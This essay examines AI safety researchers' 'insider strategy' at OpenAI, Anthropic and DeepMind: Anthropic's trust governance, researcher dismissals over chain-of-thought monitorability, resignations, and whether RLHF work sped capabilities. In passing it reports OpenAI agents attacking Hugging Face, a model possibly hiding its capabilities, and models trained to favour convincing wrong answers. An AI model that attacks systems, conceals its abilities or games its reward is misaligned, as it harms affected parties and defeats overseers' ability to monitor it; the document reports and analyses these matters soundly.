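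Since the listing changed the rule, dissolving the trust has required the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder can therefore prevent it, which removes much of the earlier danger that investors such as Amazon, Google and the pension funds would dissolve the trust on their own. But the trust's survival now depends on the founders, whom it is supposed to oversee.

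### A delay the founders oppose

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model, but tests leave it unclear whether the model is hiding what it can do. Settling the question will take three months, and a rival is about to release a similar model. The founders want to release theirs now, but the trustees think the company should wait.

The delay would be expensive. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up $10 billion in a month, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). If that growth depended on the new model and stopped for three months, the company would lose nearly $4 billion in sales and end the period earning $2.5 billion a month less than planned. It has also committed to spending almost $900 billion on computing power. A 5 per cent fall in the share price would wipe out nearly $90 billion of shareholders' wealth,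 including some held by the employees who would have to carry out the extra tests.

The decision whether to release a dangerous model would start with management and might never reach the board. Frazier found no explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board make this decision. The board's first difficulty would be finding out in time, since OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

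If the question did reach the board, the directors could legally wait. An ordinary company's directors are under pressure to put shareholders' money first. Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose board could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer even if it thought him the wrong owner. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh the interests of people its conduct affects. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic has warned investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for this reason.

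If the trust's three directors vote to wait and the founders' three vote to release, the seventh director decides. The trust nominated this director and the founders' committee accepted the choice, probably because both sides thought the person reasonable. If the seventh director votes for release, the trust loses. It could dismiss its own three directors, but they already agree with it, and it can't replace the seventh without the committee's consent. The trustees could still resign or protest in public, which would put some pressure on Anthropic now that it must answer to securities regulators and thousands of investors.

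If the seventh director votes to wait, the board orders a delay by four votes to three. The directors could in principle dismiss a chief executive who ignored them, but they would then be in the position OpenAI's board was in after it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The founders could also resist more quietly. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in this kind of fight over a few months of extra testing, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control rights.

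That would require all seven founders to agree to dissolve the trust. If their special share counts towards the shareholder majority, their votes would be enough. If it doesn't, they would also need votes from employees and outside investors, as Tallarita's description suggests, and many of those shareholders would be glad to help during a costly delay. The seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI, which is usually a point in the company's favour, but here the trust would survive only if at least one of them disagreed.

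The arrangement works far better when the founders are the cautious ones. If they wanted to delay a model by three months and investors wanted it released immediately, the investors could complain and sell their shares, but they couldn't outvote the founders, replace the trust's directors or dissolve the trust. As long as the founders still wanted to wait, the company could resist its shareholders for longer than all but a few other listed companies could.

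## What could safety staff do when they disagreed with their employer?

Most people who followed the insider strategy were ordinary employees. If they thought their company was taking too much risk, they could argue with their managers, go to the board, speak in public, refuse certain work or leave.

Staff can decide who runs a frontier AI company if nearly all of them agree, as OpenAI's employees did when they helped bring Sam Altman back in November 2023. But according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, four of the employees most worried about safety appear not to have signed the letter demanding his return: Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Cullen O'Keefe. Leike did separately call on the board to resign. All four had left the company within six months.

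### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI put Leike and Ilya Sutskever in charge of a new Superalignment team and gave them four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Alignment researchers needed computing power more than anything else, and it was also what product teams most wanted for themselves.

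OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured at the time, though later accounts often describe the promise as 20 per cent of the company's total. OpenAI kept buying more, and if its supply tripled, the team's share of the total could fall below 7 per cent without the company breaking its promise. The promise also covered four years, so OpenAI could say for a long time that the rest was still to come.

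OpenAI has not published how much compute the team received. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he said his team had been "struggling for compute", and according to press reports cited by 80,000 Hours, it never got its promised share. Leike had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for quite some time, and he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The Superalignment team had been losing people all year. William Saunders resigned in February, and in April OpenAI reportedly fired Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Sutskever left in the same week as Leike, and that Friday OpenAI closed the team, saying it would integrate the group more deeply across its research. Five months earlier, OpenAI had credited ten people on a Superalignment announcement, not counting administrators and press officers. Transformer found that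 only three of them still worked at the company.

Safety researchers who are spread across a company may learn more about a product by sitting beside the people building it, but they then have no leader who can demand a fifth of the company's computing power. The Superalignment team had a co-founder in charge, a public mission and a promised budget, about as much as safety staff have ever obtained at a company they did not run. Nobody on the team could make OpenAI provide the promised budget, and the team lasted ten months.

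### The price of criticism

Employees who left OpenAI in those years had to decide whether to sign an exit agreement. Its standard terms barred them from ever criticising the company, and from revealing that they had agreed to this. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were most of what they owned.

Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, and said he had given up his equity to be free to criticise the company. Vox published the terms in May. Within about a week, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would, dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork, and released most former employees from it.

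This was a real change in OpenAI's conduct. It started with one employee's willingness to lose a great deal of money, and public embarrassment then pushed the company to retreat. The main thing OpenAI gave up was the silence of former employees who might have spoken out. That silence had been very valuable to the company, because for years outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had signed away the right to voice them.

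Paul Christiano, who left in 2021, was among those who had signed the standard terms. He said nothing publicly about it until a forum user asked him in 2026, after his appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board. He then confirmed that he had signed and explained when and how it had happened. He said that he had held no OpenAI shares when he joined the US government's standards institute and held none now. He also disputed a critic's view that the terms forbade signers to interfere in OpenAI's relations with its staff, suppliers and investors.

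At least one person who had pressed Christiano found his reply reasonable. Still, for years people who relied on his judgement of AI companies did not know that he had promised not to disparage one of those companies. He may have had nothing harsh to say, but his readers needed to know about the agreement to judge that.

### A warning that came in time

By 2026 OpenAI's staff could speak bluntly in public. Mowshowitz collects some of their posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Mikita Balesni wrote that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

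Getting managers to act was harder. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no safeguards. The New York Times saw the messages, and its article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* also quotes OpenAI as saying that it takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

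OpenAI has since built better monitors. In October it said that they flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead in a replay (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Engineers who already know what an attack looked like can build a monitor that catches it, so this doesn't prove that monitoring in the spring would have stopped the agents. But the two employees had asked for the right kind of precaution early enough to matter, and the executives turned them down because of the release schedule.

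### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. The dismissals stemmed from a dispute over one of the few ways people can check what an AI agent is doing.

Since late 2024 OpenAI has sold reasoning models, which write out their reasoning on an internal scratchpad before they answer. People, or another AI, can read this "chain of thought" and sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI's researchers used the scratchpads to find out how hundreds of agents had worked together against Hugging Face. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that companies should preserve the ability to read models' reasoning, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta put their names to it.

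Nobody designed models to be readable in this way, and a company could lose the benefit by building models that do more of their thinking without writing it down. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing such designs. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the version he shared.

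Korbak had meanwhile become OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face attack. He had argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, so Korbak also messaged him, partly through OpenAI's messaging system and partly on Signal, an encrypted app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report confused. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security team called in the three researchers and others and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned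 all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

OpenAI gave the researchers different explanations and, they say, never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that OpenAI blamed how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says his managers told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says they accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman then told The Wall Street Journal that the company had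 no problem with the access itself, so it is hard to identify its complaint against Wang.

### The letter and the denial

On 8 October, a week after losing their jobs, the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI. It was addressed to the company's board members, the Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory bodies, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and to keep letting its safety researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, so that employees would not have to guess what was allowed.

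In the letter, the researchers denied being the source of The Information's article. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also claimed board members and top executives knew about their outside contacts. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, also denies leaking anything to reporters.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They did not say what the breach was, because the company generally keeps employment matters private. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never fired anyone for doing so.

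Both sides agree on the investigation, the chats and the dismissals. The three had also been pressing the company about monitoring for months, and had been in touch with the outsider it suspected. The two sides disagree about OpenAI's motive, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. OpenAI may have found something serious that it can't legally discuss. Many employers would worry about staff exchanging disappearing messages with an outsider on an unapproved app, even though Korbak calls this basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI may instead have wanted to get rid of three critics and searched their phones for a reason to dismiss them. Mowshowitz thinks either is possible, but notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers.

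OpenAI's record explains some of that distrust. After it fired Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He believes he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

The research leaders wrote that they agreed with the letter on monitoring, but their version was weaker. The researchers had asked OpenAI to preserve monitorability, and the company replied that this "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", which leaves open what it will do if its competitors refuse. OpenAI has done more on auditors, running a pilot that placed researchers from METR and Redwood inside the company to assess its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it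 could share.

Whatever the motive, the dismissals made it riskier to do what Korbak and Balesni had done. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They gave him until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a firing offence.

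### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon was not on a safety team. For three years, first at OpenAI and from May 2026 at Anthropic, he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text, images and code. He had moved because he thought Anthropic was more open about the dangers. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack alarmed him. He took his worries to his bosses and considered a safety job, but decided that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*

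He resigned on 7 September with a long public post. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He asked researchers elsewhere to consider whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", which is the first premise of the insider strategy.

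*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two people who still worked at Anthropic supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was right about what the staff believed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

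Hubinger and Marks did not say that they would leave, and Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best. But their posts showed the public that the people in charge of making these systems safe did not think they knew how, a point that company statements had tended to blur.

Coxon quickly gained an audience few staff researchers have. On 5 October he testified to New York City Council, as did Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon contract. Coxon told the councillors that the "kill switch" they were considering might help in the short term, but that the country needed to slow frontier AI development. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that one of the council's bills would give whistleblowers a share of any fines resulting from their reports.

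### Thirteen hundred signatures

Staff could also protest without resigning. In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for the means to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. It asked the US government to act and sought an international effort that would give safety research time to catch up. By September, more than 1,300 people had signed, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Wang, who signed the letter, guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier company employees.

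A tenth of the workforce can't stop a company from training a model. But the letter disproved a common assumption about what employees would say in public. In an earlier forum debate, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind wrote that he would be shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, publicly asked for all the companies to be shut down. The July letter asked for much less, and 26 times as many people signed it.

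The companies' leaders then moved towards the signers' position. In September, Dario Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing AI research. The letter probably helped, but so did Coxon's resignation and, above all, the attack on Hugging Face, which had frightened politicians and the public. But on 28 August, between the letter and the endorsements, OpenAI had begun training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

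### Does the job change what people say?

Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* that working at such companies damages people's judgement and makes them keep quiet.

He starts with the habit of justifying a job by its consequences. Anyone can imagine many ways the future might go, with or without a particular project. A researcher who wants an exciting, well-paid job can therefore nearly always find a scenario in which taking it helps. This doesn't require lying, only paying more attention to the convenient scenarios than to the others.

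Colleagues might correct this, but Ngo thinks the AI safety community was very bad at doing so. Its members were afraid to criticise powerful people in public and thought it virtuous to assume that those who disagreed with them were honestly mistaken, so nobody established who was fooling themselves or lying. He says that Altman, and to a lesser extent Amodei, got the benefit of the doubt for years while they were gathering enormous power.

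Ngo uses his own behavior as part of his evidence. While writing the history, he looked up an old forum post that questioned the community's reluctance to challenge AGI companies, and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI, and is now horrified by how "sycophantic" he was. He also looked for public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's years there and found only an endorsement of its safety team.

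People rarely invent stories that make them look this bad, so Ngo's account of his own conduct deserves some weight. But it relies on his own memory of his motives. Christiano's silence could also have other explanations. Few employees attack their employer in public, as Ngo grants, though he holds the leaders of a movement to a higher standard.

Ngo's theory fits the behaviour of staff in 2026 less well. Balesni, Korbak, Hubinger and Marks all said alarming things about their industry or their employers while still working for them. If their jobs had corrupted their judgement, it was not in the way Ngo describes. One could reply in Ngo's defence that they spoke only after a frightening incident, when speaking had become easier, and that two of the four soon lost their jobs.

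The Google DeepMind researcher gave a more mundane explanation for staff silence. Staff at a large company need permission to talk to journalists or appear on podcasts, and they keep getting it only if they are careful. Press officers often have the right to edit a recording. He tries to say only true things and to avoid subjects on which he can't say anything worthwhile. He accepted that people who watch him may draw some wrong conclusions about what he thinks, but he thought the good he could do inside the company justified this. His opponent in the debate replied that the public bore the harm, because they hear hopeful talk about alignment research and assume that the scientists have things under control.

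People who defend staying say that outsiders lack information and an audience. They are largely right about information. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave it access, and the two employees who warned about monitoring knew about the problem because they worked there. Some outsiders are now gaining more access. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, though it will restrict what they can share about the design of its models.

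The claim about audience looks weaker after 2026. The two employees who wrote privately to OpenAI's executives failed to persuade them, and nobody outside heard about it for months. Coxon reached a national audience within a day of leaving Anthropic. But he got much of that attention because he had just been an insider, an advantage that resigning could give him only once.

### Shares and donations

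The financial stakes of speaking out became much larger when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, according to NPR, or about $44 million each on average. If that total includes the seven founders, who own more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Holdings also differ widely between early and recent recruits.

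A safety researcher at Anthropic who calls for a three-month delay is therefore asking colleagues to accept a financial loss, and may take one too. Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor, thinks employees' shares could influence how they make decisions about risk. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depended on the share price after that.

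The listing also makes it easier to leave. Kokotajlo had to give up his claim to shares that he couldn't freely sell. Someone who can sell shares on the stock market will eventually have enough money never to need another job, and Anthropic can't take that money back. Wealth on this scale may increase both loyalty and resignations, and it is too early to say which effect will be larger.

Donations extend these ties beyond the company. Many early employees came from effective altruism, where giving away much of one's income is normal. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the founders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. If staff gave away a tenth of $232 billion, charities would receive about $23 billion, more than 700 times what Open Philanthropy paid for its partnership with OpenAI. Some of this would probably go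 to groups that research AI safety, evaluate Anthropic's models or lobby for laws that would bind the company.

Such groups could do a lot of good with the money, but they would also have a reason to go easy on the company whose share price sets their budget, even if no donor asks them to. Ngo writes that people in the field find it hard to consider alternatives because they want to stay in existing networks of "power, money, and ideological security". Donations from Anthropic's staff would bring many people who never worked there into such a network.

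### Stay, refuse or quit

Coxon's resignation started an argument on the community's forums about whether others should resign too. A writer called Kabir proposed that worried employees should refuse to do harmful work and make the company fire them, rather than quit. He argued that executives want to look thoughtful and sincere, and would rather negotiate than explain to other staff why they had fired a respected colleague for acting on conscience. An employee who resigns also makes room for a replacement with fewer scruples.

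Oliver Habryka doubted that a company would make a martyr of an employee who objected, since it could give the objector a pleasant job with no influence and wait for a mistake that would make a dismissal look reasonable. Others pointed out that anyone can verify a resignation, whereas an employee who claims to be resisting from within may only be making excuses. One commenter had joined OpenAI determined not to work on anything harmful, including capabilities, and had succeeded, but attributed this to an unusually relaxed manager and a culture that had since changed.

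The October dismissals fit Habryka's prediction better than Kabir's. Balesni, Korbak and Wang were respected and outspoken, and OpenAI dismissed all three on official grounds unrelated to their views. But they had not refused to work, so Kabir's proposal remains largely untested.

Another participant cited a 2024 study by Pinckney and Trilling on how people inside institutions respond when an elected government undermines democracy. Insiders who refused to cooperate succeeded in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for those who only protested in words. When outside campaigners relied mainly on quiet persuasion, the institution moved in their direction about 39 per cent of the time, while campaigns that relied on pressure did worse than no campaign at all. These are correlations from a small sample, and a company is not a government, but they are some evidence for refusing particular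 tasks and some reason to doubt that the loudest protest works best.

For many employees, the decision to stay or resign depends on what they expect others to do. In the earlier debate, an Anthropic employee who works on capabilities wrote that a global moratorium lasting decades would probably be better than the present course. He stayed because he thought it valuable for Anthropic to have influence, and because he believed that few people at rival companies reasoned as he did. He said he would probably quit if large numbers of them felt the same way. Hundreds of people may privately be making the same calculation, each waiting for evidence of what the others think. The July letter provided some evidence, although signing it was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

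People who favour quitting can point to Kokotajlo, whose refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement led the company to change its terms, and to Coxon, who prompted his former colleagues to make public statements. They have not yet shown that a resignation made a company delay or cancel a model. The case for staying is hard to assess because it rests on work that few people see. The best-documented private warning at OpenAI failed.

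The two approaches also depend on each other. Coxon resigned days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, which he called "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". METR needed help from inside OpenAI to write the report. Its main technical contact there was Korbak, who had publicly said he was unhappy with OpenAI but had stayed at the company. OpenAI fired him five weeks after the report came out.

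## Did safety researchers' own work speed up AI capabilities?

Some safety researchers who joined AI companies developed the training method that made chatbots pleasant to use, and several led the effort to build larger language models. Critics consider this the worst result of the insider strategy.

Their criticism combines three claims that need different evidence: that the research improved AI products, that it brought AGI closer, and that it did more harm than good. Each could be true without the next. There is strong evidence that the research improved products. It probably also brought AGI closer, but estimates of how much range from days to years. Nobody has shown whether the research left the world better or worse off.

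### How RLHF works

A language model that has only read internet text learns to continue whatever it is reading. If you ask it a question, it may answer, or it may write five more questions of the same kind. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those preferences for training:

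1. People compare answers. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a paid labeller ranks them or picks the better of two.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns the labellers' preferences. It gives each answer a score, and its developers train it until the scores predict which answers the labellers chose.
3. The language model trains against the reward model. It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

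The usual formula for the reward model gives the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and 73 per cent when A scores one point higher. Once trained, the reward model can score far more answers than people could read, which makes the method affordable.

The reward model only approximates the labellers' judgment, however, so a language model trained against it for too long learns to produce answers that score well but that people dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score when the model's writing drifts too far from how it wrote before. The penalty doesn't help if labellers prefer a convincing wrong answer to a correct one, which will happen more often as AI takes on work that people find hard to check.

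### From backflips to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015 and began working on it full time at OpenAI in 2017. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he recalls that most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on. He considered starting with artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people's feedback would make a more convincing demonstration.

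They worked with colleagues including Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. In one test, a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated figure and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The agents learned their tasks from feedback on less than 1 per cent of what they did.

Christiano saw RLHF as groundwork for methods that interested him more, such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge work too hard to judge alone. These methods need a model that can learn from costly human judgements, and nobody had one in 2017.

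Applying RLHF to language took longer. An early trial in 2017 looked unpromising. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team trained models to summarise text. According to a comment on *What just happened?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky liked the resulting paper because the researchers had realised that the method "breaks down if you load it too much" and had measured the effect. Ryan Lowe then led the work to put RLHF into OpenAI's products, which produced InstructGPT in early 2022.

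OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3, its largest language model at the time. It trained models of several sizes, first to imitate good answers written by contractors and then with RLHF. When labellers compared answers, they preferred those from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, cautioned that the result is probably inflated because OpenAI had trained the small model to please its labellers. OpenAI's paper reports similar preferences among labellers who had supplied none of the training data, which partly answers her concern, though they were also contractors OpenAI paid to rate answers. Richard Ngo, who had relied on the comparison in his history, first replied that the difference in size was large enough to survive a correction, but later accepted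 that a correction might reduce it greatly.

The comparison also measures what people like rather than what a model can do. There is no reason to think the small model knew more than the large one, but it was better at giving people what they asked for, which is worth a lot to a company that sells AI.

ChatGPT also drew on WebGPT, a project to teach GPT models to look things up online. John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the start and had developed the learning algorithm OpenAI used for RLHF, was working on WebGPT by 2021. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment work, arguing roughly that a model that can look up facts will be more honest. The argument persuaded several safety-minded researchers to join, including Jacob Hilton and William Saunders. One member of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team says he told everyone involved that it was obviously not a good argument.

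WebGPT's browsing was unreliable, but the project gave OpenAI a question-and-answer format and a working RLHF system. A researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch.

### Who made the models bigger

RLHF is of little use without a capable language model. GPT-1 was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, and had nothing to do with alignment research. Amodei then pushed to train a larger version on more text with more computing power. Around 2018 he had written a long, unreleased document on how far computing power could take AI, so he thought larger models mattered.

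He gave a safety reason for building them. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving, whose group had struggled to make weaker models follow instructions, supported the plan. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the plan inside the company. Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2.

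GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when a training run on a few dozen chips still counted as large. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. According to Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. Ngo believes Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

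The research argument had some merit, because RLHF did need stronger language models. But it does not explain the hurry. A lead helps safety only if the company uses it for safety work before others catch up. OpenAI was offering outside developers access to GPT-3 by June 2020, and it published a paper describing the model.

Amodei also had powerful allies with other motives. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scale, Greg Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to make the biggest bet possible. Without Amodei they might have scaled more slowly, but they probably wouldn't have stopped.

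In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published a paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictable the gains were. Four of the seven people who now control Anthropic co-wrote it. The team measured a model's loss, the size of its errors in predicting the next piece of text, and found that it fell along a smooth curve as the model grew. The formula is L = (c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. Ten times as many parameters therefore reduce the loss by about 16 per cent, if data and computing power don't run short. Curves like this let a company estimate how much better a larger model would be before paying to train it. Ngo says the paper did a lot to convince academic researchers that AGI was plausible.

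In *What just happened?* Ngo originally cited the paper as proof that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even work that sped up the field so directly. He withdrew that claim after one reader pointed out that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and another said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publication. Ngo still finds it odd that the paper would be published against the wishes of the person who led the work, and he suspects the source was too kind to Amodei. But Ngo had only inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's role in the research.

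### The same path at DeepMind and Anthropic

Irving joined DeepMind in October 2019 and argued there for language models. Demis Hassabis thought language was of limited value to a machine without experience of the physical world, and the company had paid little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2. Irving reproduced "Language Is Enough", a memo he had written at OpenAI, in which he argued that text already contains the knowledge of people who have that experience. Sebastian Mallaby, in a passage that Ngo quotes, concludes that Irving's arrival tipped DeepMind in favour of language models.

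In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which DeepMind presented as alignment research. According to Ngo, Sparrow was important for the later development of Google's Gemini models. Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy. He later said that the raw models were not compelling to talk to and that RLHF was needed "to build a real chatbot."

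"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment", Anthropic's first paper, proposed studying alignment by trying to make a general language assistant helpful, honest and harmless. It said that alignment research had mostly been narrow or speculative because researchers had no capable general-purpose AI to study, and that this was no longer an excuse now that large language models existed.

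Ngo objects that Anthropic invented an assistant, a predecessor of Claude, in order to have something to align, rather than making an existing assistant safer. He calls this "ironic to the point of absurdity". His description is accurate, but the plan was not absurd for a company that meant to keep the assistant in the laboratory, as Anthropic did with the first Claude in 2022. The work was still bound to produce commercially useful knowledge, because a more helpful assistant is a better product.

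### Would simpler training have worked as well?

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in a retrospective published in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. One of his main arguments was that RLHF made little difference to what companies could sell. He thought OpenAI could have had much the same success by training ChatGPT to imitate good dialogues. He also thought ChatGPT impressed people because it was free and easy to use, and because few of them had noticed how much the underlying models had improved.

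Oliver Habryka disagreed in the discussion below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been available for much longer without causing nearly as much excitement. He also thought that enough good dialogues for a model to imitate would have been much harder to produce, and that imitation would have given OpenAI less control over what the model said. Earlier chatbots had often embarrassed their makers by saying something offensive.

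Two OpenAI models offer a rough test of how much human feedback improved performance. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers and text-davinci-003 with a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so the reward model may not account for the whole difference. Text-davinci-002 also learned partly from answers that human reviewers had rated most highly, so it doesn't show how well a model would perform without human feedback.

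Habryka's best counterexample was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which soon became notorious for unhinged replies. He thought Sydney was an example of what a company gets without RLHF, but an outsider had only guessed that Microsoft hadn't used it. Another participant thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

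Ngo cites the InstructGPT result against Christiano, but that result doesn't settle the question either. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 that had been given neither the written examples nor RLHF, so their preference doesn't show which of the two made the difference.

Training models to do what people want made them much easier to sell, and safety researchers did much of this work at all three companies. It remains uncertain how much of the gain came from RLHF in particular. Safety and capability also overlap beyond RLHF. *Safetywashing* found that about half the safety benchmarks it examined, including those for matching human preferences, were highly correlated with models' general capabilities, according to a co-author in the discussion of Ngo's history.

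### Days, months or years

Better products bring AGI closer mainly by attracting money and people. In early 2023 Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and he credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. He assumed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI that year, and that how well particular products did could shift the total by $50 billion to $125 billion. The $10 billion he attributed to ChatGPT was 8 to 20 per cent of that possible shift.

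Christiano had called the figure unreasonable, but he had been thinking of a narrower kind of investment. Once Habryka explained his total, Christiano accepted that an extra 2 to 5 per cent was plausible. They still disagreed about how far it would advance AGI, because Habryka expected this money to go into AGI much more directly than most spending on AI. The estimates in the discussions differ mainly because they cover different things:

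| Source of the estimate | What it covers | How much sooner AGI comes |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano, in the comments | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
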